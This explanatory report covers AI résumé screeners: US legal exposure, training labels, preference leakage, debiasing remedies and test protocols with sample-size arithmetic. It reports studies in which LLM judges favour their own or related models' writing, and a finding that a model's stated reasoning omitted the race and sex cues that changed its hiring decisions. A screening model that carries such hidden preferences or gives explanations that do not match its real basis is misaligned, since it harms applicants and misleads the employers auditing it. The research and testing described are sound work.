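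The case is now in federal court, and in April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company says it isn't a consumer reporting agency because it makes software that employers use internally to analyse information applicants provide. The two sides disagree about where the data come from, which could matter a great deal because a screener that reads only the submitted résumé looks much less like a credit bureau than one that collects outside information. In October, Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still described the suit as a test of this question.

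If the plaintiffs win, the FCRA would impose a duty of accuracy that applies whether or not a protected group is harmed. Reporting agencies must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" of information about a person. An applicant could use this to challenge a false statement that they had never run a payroll. It is much less clear that they could challenge a score of 6 that would have been a 7 if a chatbot had written their application, because a score is closer to an opinion than a fact.

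### Federal policy since 2025

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. Early in 2025, the EEOC removed its guidance on the adverse impact of AI hiring tools from its website. Executive Order 14281, issued that April, made disparate impact enforcement a low priority for agencies, and in September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 also challenges the legal basis of the EEOC's guidelines.

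For AI hiring, this removes a potential enforcer more than an active one. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the EEOC had never brought its own case against an employer's use of AI, although it had filed a brief supporting Mobley. An executive order can't repeal disparate-impact liability, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Private plaintiffs can still sue, but they have to find the evidence and pay for the experts themselves.

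### Can writing source stand in for a protected trait?

Using a chatbot is not a protected trait. Applicants can choose to use one, and employers may lawfully prefer many irrelevant things, such as a neat layout. On this view, a screener that favours machine-written text may be a bad product, but it isn't discriminatory.

A neutral feature can stand in for a protected one. Illinois bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, and California's civil rights regulations define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. In *Mobley*, a plaintiff who has had cancer alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from medical leave and gaps in employment. Judge Lin let her add these allegations without deciding whether they were true.

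The correlation between age and using AI to write looks weak. In the Census Bureau's figures, 34% of workers under 50 and 29% of older workers used AI for writing at work. If job applicants were similar and using AI raised the chance of selection by 40%, as in the earlier shortlist example, the older group's selection rate would be 1.116/1.136 of the younger group's, or about 2% lower. With selection rates near 20%, a gap that small would be statistically significant only with roughly 100,000 applicants in each group. A large vendor's customers receive that many applications, but a single employer rarely would.

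If a plaintiff proved that the screener caused a significant gap, Title VII would require the employer to show that its practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. That is difficult if the score rises when a chatbot rewrites the same facts. An age claim is easier to defend against, because the employer needs only a reasonable factor other than age. Disparate impact law can therefore force someone to check whether a screener measures ability, but only after a protected group has visibly lost out.

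The proxy argument may be stronger against employers who reject applications that look machine-written than against those whose screeners prefer them. People writing in a second language seem to use AI more, and detectors have wrongly flagged their unaided writing far more often than that of native speakers. An employer who rejects applications using such a detector could therefore face a claim under Title VII, which bars discrimination based on national origin.

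## How should a screening model be trained and tested?

An employer should train a screener on judgements about candidates' qualifications. It should then test whether the screener finds the better-qualified candidate and whether rewording an application changes the result. In experiments, several remedies have reduced screeners' preference for machine-written text. But a screener that picked applicants at random wouldn't have this preference either, so a useless screener could pass a test that measures only the preference.

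### What should the model learn to predict?

Some employers don't train their screening model. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose models unmodified. The employer's prompt and rubric then determine what the model looks for. Anyone who does train a screener needs labeled past applications, and the choice of label determines what the model learns.

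Past hiring decisions are the easiest labels to get, because the applicant tracking system already stores them. A model trained on them learns to predict whom recruiters chose, so it also learns any bias in those choices. If the recruiters treated names as employers did in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a model that copied them perfectly would pass applicants with Black names a third less often than those with White names. Old decisions also come from a time when a tailored letter was better evidence of ability, so the model may learn to reward tailoring that employers now discount.

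Past decisions are also a poor standard for testing. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares general LLMs with a specialised hiring model and concludes that one model can be both accurate and fair. As Castleman and colleagues point out, the paper measures accuracy as overlap with people whom employers had already hired. A model could therefore score well just by imitating recruiters.

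Job performance is closer to what an employer wants to know, but an employer observes it only for the people it hired, which can badly mislead a model. Suppose an employer rates skill out of 10, adds 3 points for polished writing, and hires everyone who scores at least 10. Applicants with polished writing need a skill rating of at least 7, and the others need a 10. Even if polish and skill are unrelated among applicants, the hires without polished writing will be more skilled on average, so a model trained on the hires' performance would learn that polished writing predicts worse work.

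A practical compromise is for people who know the job to rate past applicants against specific requirements, using a plain list of facts without names or the original prose. These raters can be wrong or biased too, but an employer can compare their ratings and investigate disagreements. The training data can also include each application in both human and machine wording with the same rating, so that favouring either wording doesn't help the model predict the ratings. This works only if both versions contain the same facts.

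### Can labels from another model pass on its tastes?

An employer could save money by having a language model write the labels. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) show a risk of using related models for training and evaluation. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the smaller models' answers to new questions.

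The measure compares the win rates that two judges give the same small model. If w is the win rate from the judge that supplied its training data and v is the win rate from the other judge, then

excess = (w − m)/m, where m = (w + v)/2

If GPT-4o gives the model it trained a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same model 40%, m is 50% and the excess is 20%. The *preference leakage score* averages this excess over the two small models in a comparison.

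The scores were 24% and 28% for GPT-4o paired with Gemini, and 16% and 22% for Llama paired with Gemini. They were close to zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama, so leakage doesn't occur between every pair of models. The average fell from 24% to 9% when the judge was a different model from the same series as the data's source, such as GPT-4-turbo for GPT-4o, and to 3% when the judge came from an older series by the same developer.

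The judges were no better than chance at recognising answers from the models they had helped to train, but a simple classifier was 82% accurate at identifying which large model had supplied the training data. The small models had therefore acquired distinctive features, which the judges apparently favoured without identifying their source.

These small models were trained to write answers rather than screen applications, and most of them learned by copying whole answers. In a variation closer to labelling, the large models only chose the better of two answers, the small models learned from those choices, and the score was 5%. Labels may therefore pass on less of a model's preferences than examples of its writing do, but Li and colleagues didn't train a screener on model-written labels, so the size of the effect in hiring is unknown.

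A vendor that both trains and tests a screener on GPT's grades learns only how well the screener copies GPT. The grades used for testing need to come from people, or at least from another developer's model.

### Telling the screener to ignore authorship

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Xu and colleagues tested their instruction to ignore authorship on three screeners. They also tried having each screener choose résumés by majority vote with two small models, Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3.2-3B. The table gives the adjusted difference in percentage points, and the last column shows what that difference would be under the vote if the small models chose at random.

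| Screener | No remedy | Instruction | Vote | Vote with two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 | 36 |

The instruction helped Llama most. With its remaining difference of 61 points, GPT-4o would still pick its own summary over an equivalent human one about 80% of the time.

Such instructions are also unreliable. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, telling GPT-4o to ignore attitudes to AI made its preference stronger. Li and colleagues tried a similar warning on GPT-4, using answers that people had already compared. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related model's answer than wrongly rejected it. The gap was 17.8 points without the warning and 18.3 with it. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3. An employer could make a similar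 adjustment, but would need applications that people had already judged.

### Why voting can look better than it is

Two voters who toss coins halve any preference. Suppose the main screener picks machine text with probability q. The coin tossers both vote for the machine text a quarter of the time and both vote for the human text a quarter of the time. They split in the remaining half, and then the main screener decides. The machine text therefore wins with probability

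P = 1/4 + q/2

The difference between the two texts' chances is 2P − 1 = (2q − 1)/2, which is half of what it was.

Adding two coin tossers also weakens a screener's preference for better candidates. A screener that picks the better candidate 90% of the time on its own would do so only 70% of the time with them (1/4 + 0.9/2), so its advantage over guessing would fall from 40 points to 20.

This is a serious concern because authorship and the measured features of the text were almost useless for predicting the smaller voter's choices, and only slightly better for predicting the other's. Xu and colleagues don't report checking the accuracy of either the vote or the instruction, so it isn't clear how much useful judgement was lost.

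The preference fell by more than half, which coin tosses alone wouldn't explain. The small models may have tended to agree with each other for reasons unrelated to merit, such as favouring whichever résumé came first. If they agree in a fraction a of cases and are equally likely to agree on either résumé, the preference shrinks to 1 − a of its original size. An a of roughly 60% to 70% would produce the published figures. Two such models would reduce accuracy even more than two coin tossers, because they would outvote the main screener more often.

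A vote among capable models from different developers wouldn't lose accuracy in this way, but it probably wouldn't remove much of the preference, because capable models tend to share it.

### Extracting the facts

Another approach is to keep the application's prose from the scoring model. One model reads the application and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as job titles, dates, licences and the number of employees on the payroll the candidate ran. A second model, or an ordinary program, scores only the form. "Ran monthly wages for 80 staff" and a polished sentence about the same work should both become "payroll: yes; employees: 80".

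The fields have to be narrow, because if the form has a box for "main achievements", the extracting model may copy the applicant's polished sentence into it, and the scorer will still see the style. Narrow fields leave out unusual strengths that nobody anticipated, so a person still needs access to the original. Extraction also records invented qualifications the same way as real ones, and Takano found that chatbots often add claims that the original résumé doesn't support.

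Nobody seems to have measured how much extraction reduces the preference for machine-written text. An employer can check its own system by running it on a human-written résumé and a model's rewrite that is meant to be faithful, then comparing the extracted forms. Any difference is an error by either the writer model or the extractor.

### Rewriting every application with one model

An employer could instead have one model rewrite every application before scoring, to remove traces of the original style so that the score doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. In practice some traces remain, and the rewriting model can invent or drop facts about a candidate who never sees the new version.

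The evidence on whether rewriting works is mixed. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced judges' preference for their own answers, but the preference returned when differences in style were removed more completely. They suggest that judges can recognise and favour their own work through its content as well as its wording.

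However, there may have been little true self-preference for rewriting to remove, because ordinary mistakes could account for much of what it seemed to change. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same kind of reading comprehension questions, with their control for ordinary mistakes. Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers 35% of the time, but this was only 6.5 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B voted for their own wrong answers less often than for other models'.

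Li and colleagues also tested having another model rewrite text to neutralise its style. This cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT paired with Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama paired with Gemini. Paraphrasing didn't help in their separate test on answers that people had compared. None of these experiments used job applications, so an employer would have to test rewriting on its own screener.

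### The two-ticket scheme

In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) propose that the employer rewrite each application, score both the submitted text and the rewrite, and keep the higher score. A bad rewrite then can't lower an applicant's score, and the employer doesn't need to know who used AI.

In their model, an LLM replaces an application's style and leaves the candidate's qualifications alone. For a candidate whose original text falls short of the pass mark,

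chance of passing = 1 − (chance that the candidate's rewrite fails) × (chance that the employer's rewrite fails)

Suppose two equally qualified candidates use different writer models, whose rewrites pass 60% and 20% of the time, a gap of 40 points. If the employer's own rewrite passes half the time, the candidates' chances rise to 80% (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) and 60% (1 − 0.8 × 0.5), and the gap falls to 20 points.

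Cohen and colleagues prove that the scheme can't widen the gap or reduce the share of qualified candidates who pass. The proof about qualified candidates assumes that no unqualified candidate reaches the pass mark and that the pass mark is the same with and without the scheme. An employer can guarantee the second condition by using a model no better than the best one applicants use.

They also prove that repeated rewriting by the employer eliminates the gap if the employer's model is at least as good as the applicants' best. An employer can be sure of meeting both conditions only if its model is about as good as the applicants' best.

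The weakest part of the proof is its assumption about unqualified candidates. In the researchers' own trial for a product manager job, unqualified résumés rewritten by GPT-4o and some other models scored as high as qualified résumés that had not been rewritten. Each extra rewrite also gives an unqualified candidate another chance to pass. If one rewrite has a 1% chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent rewrites will pass. An employer with four interview slots would have to raise the pass mark anyway, and the proof would no longer apply.

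The test of the scheme used 520 real résumés from the technology sector, half from project managers and half from designers. A résumé counted as qualified if it came from the right occupation. One group of applicants could have GPT-4o rewrite their résumés, while the other had a weaker model or none. The employer also used GPT-4o.

| Job and other group's model | Qualified candidates who pass | Gap between groups |
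|---|---|---|
| Project manager, none | 11% → 14% | 10 → 5 points |
| Project manager, GPT-3.5 | 9% → 11% | 9 → 8 |
| Designer, none | 22% → 38% | 27 → 1 |
| Designer, GPT-3.5 | 26% → 30% | 15 → 8 |

The gap narrowed in every row, most when the other group had no AI. When that group had GPT-4o-mini, the gap was small to begin with. But even in its best result for the project manager job, the scheme rejected 86% of all qualified candidates. The scorer measured word similarity between résumé and advertisement, as older screening software does, so an LLM screener could respond to rewriting quite differently.

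### Why tests need the real prompt

A screener can pass a test with a simple prompt and fail with the prompt an employer uses. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed this for race and sex. They gave models real résumés with different names and one of four instructions against discrimination. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

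Adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page raised the gap in favour of Black candidates from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B. The gap reached 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

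Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and its reasoning didn't mention race or sex for any of the 63. Reading the models' explanations therefore wouldn't have revealed the problem. An employer has to compare a model's decisions on the same résumé under different names, with the same job description, company text and selection instructions used for real applicants.

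### Editing the model from inside

Karvonen and Marks also reduced the gaps by editing the models' *activations*, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations for texts about Black and White people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, u, that represents race in the model. They did the same for sex. If v is an activation and b is the midpoint between the two groups along u, the edited activation is

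v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far v lies along the direction. If v·u averages 3 in one group and 1 in the other, the edit sets it to 2 for everyone and leaves the rest of each activation unchanged.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It worked on real résumés, although the researchers had found the directions using invented scenarios. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college affiliation, which would have remained if names had been removed. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two others.

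This is the best-supported remedy for demographic bias covered here, but it requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that uses a hosted model through its developer's service can't apply it. The experiments mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and a general knowledge test doesn't show whether a screener still picks the right candidates.

A similar edit might work on the preference for machine text. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) tested four such edits on verdicts where a judge had wrongly favoured its own answer. Three of them reversed 97% of these verdicts, while further training reversed 49% and a warning in the prompt reversed none. However, the edits also tended to reverse verdicts where the judge had been right to prefer its own answer. Voting with unreliable models can also remove good judgements along with the bias.

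### Can the screener find the better candidate?

All these remedies need to be tested for accuracy, which requires pairs of candidates where one is clearly better. Castleman and colleagues built such pairs from 186 real job advertisements. They started with a résumé that met every requirement, then removed one, two or three required qualifications or added the same number of preferred ones. An accurate screener should choose the résumé with more of the qualifications. Two models wrote the résumés, in case a screener favoured its own writing.

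Screeners could also decline to choose, which counted as a failure when one candidate was better. The last column below shows approximately how often screeners were right when they did choose.

| Screener | Found the better candidate, one qualification apart | Three apart | Right when it picked someone, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | Over 99% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 99% |
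| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 92% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 47% | 82% | 97% |

Llama 3.3-70B looks worse than a much smaller Llama model when the candidates differ by one qualification, but nearly all its failures were refusals to choose. An employer could have a person review those pairs, though it would lose that safeguard if the software forced a choice.

The reverse test compares equally qualified candidates, so the right answer is a tie. When the candidates' names or activities suggested their race or sex, most of the models picked a winner in more than 10% of pairs. Some models justified the choice with differences that didn't exist, such as "better formatting".

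Castleman and colleagues call good performance on these tests necessary but not sufficient. Real candidates rarely differ by a neat list of qualifications, and accuracy fell by about nine points on average when they used real résumés from Reddit. Most importantly, they didn't test a better candidate who wrote unaided against a weaker one who used a chatbot. A test of a screener should include that comparison.

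### A test protocol

The following procedure combines the useful parts of these experiments:

1. Fix the candidates. Use real applications for the job in question, with permission, and have qualified people decide who is stronger before anyone rewrites the text. Roy and colleagues had fifteen experts check the order of their constructed résumés.
2. Vary the writing. Keep each candidate's own text and have several writer models revise it without adding facts. Include the screener's own model, models from other developers and a small one. Check the facts in every version.
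3. Run every version through the complete system, with the real prompt, documents and pass mark. Run each one several times, since scores vary.
4. Measure selection rates for each kind of writing, displacement from the shortlist, and agreement with the human judges.
5. Subtract the baseline, which is the result when all candidates use the same writer.
6. Repeat the analysis by sex, race and other relevant groups, and report impact ratios beside it. Repeat the whole test whenever the model or prompt changes.

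The baseline matters because a screener makes mistakes even when the writing is equal. Suppose it agrees with the judges in 88% of pairs where both candidates used the same writer, 80% where only the weaker candidate used a chatbot, and 93% where only the stronger one did. When only the weaker candidate uses a chatbot, the screener picks the stronger one 8 percentage points less often than at baseline. Averaging the last two figures would hide most of this drop, because the 86.5% average is only 1.5 points below the baseline.

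Pagan and colleagues recommend repeating such audits periodically because writer models and screeners both change. Using new job advertisements also helps, since developers may have trained newer models on an old test. Employers should keep some old cases so that they can tell whether a changed result comes from the screener or from the new material.

### How many candidates does a test need?

Suppose a screener passes 20% of candidates with their own text, and the employer wants to detect a rise to 25% when a chatbot revises it. Each candidate appears in both versions. If g is the share who pass only with the chatbot's text and l is the share who pass only with their own, the number of candidates required is about

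n = 7.85 × (g + l)/(g − l)²

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 10% of candidates gain from the chatbot and 5% lose, n is 7.85 × 0.15/0.05², or about 470. Testing different people in each condition would take about 1,090 people per condition, because differences between candidates would add noise.

| Question for the test | Approximate sample |
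|---|---|
| Does one writer model raise the selection rate by 5 points? | 470 candidates |
| Does any of five writer models do so? | 700 candidates |
| Does the advantage differ by 5 points between two groups? | 940 candidates in each group |
| Is net displacement 5 points on average? | 32 vacancies |
| How often does the screener agree with human judges? | 400 pairs, for a margin of 3.5 points |

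The second row uses a stricter significance level because making five comparisons increases the chance of a false alarm. The displacement row assumes that the result varies between vacancies with a standard deviation of 10 points. The agreement figure assumes a rate of about 85%. If three people each spend three minutes on each of the 400 pairs, the judging takes 60 hours in total.

Testing an inconsistent screener requires a larger sample. If random changes between runs raise g + l from 15% to 25% without changing the average advantage, the required sample in the first row rises to 785 candidates. Averaging several runs for each application reduces this noise.

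A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the screener is neutral. With 470 candidates and no measured difference, the true advantage could still be about 3.5 points in either direction. The employer should decide before the test how large an advantage it will tolerate, and approve the screener only if the whole margin of error falls within that limit.

Small employers can't run a test this large for each vacancy, but a vendor can run it for each type of job and share the results. The employer would then need to run a smaller check with its own prompt, since company details can change a screener's decisions.

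### What only outcomes can show

This protocol can show that a screener's choices depend on who or what wrote the text, but not that the people the screener selects do the job better. The human judges may be wrong about which qualifications matter, and a screener whose choices match theirs would repeat their mistakes.

The test also cannot show whether applicants who use AI make better employees, because it gives the same candidates different texts and so, by design, removes any real difference between people who use chatbots and people who don't. If the job involves using chatbots well, an employer might have reason to value that skill, but a work sample would measure it more directly than the polish of a cover letter.

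To learn about the people a screener rejects, an employer has to interview some of them. It could reserve one interview per vacancy for someone chosen at random from below the pass mark, without telling the interviewer which candidate that is. If 12 of these candidates had passed the interview after 100 vacancies, the true pass rate among rejected candidates would probably be between about 6% and 18%. The employer could compare this with the rate for candidates the screener chose, and later compare the job performance of those it hired from each group. Few of the randomly chosen candidates would be hired, so comparing performance would take much longer, and the screener's model would probably have changed before the comparison was finished.
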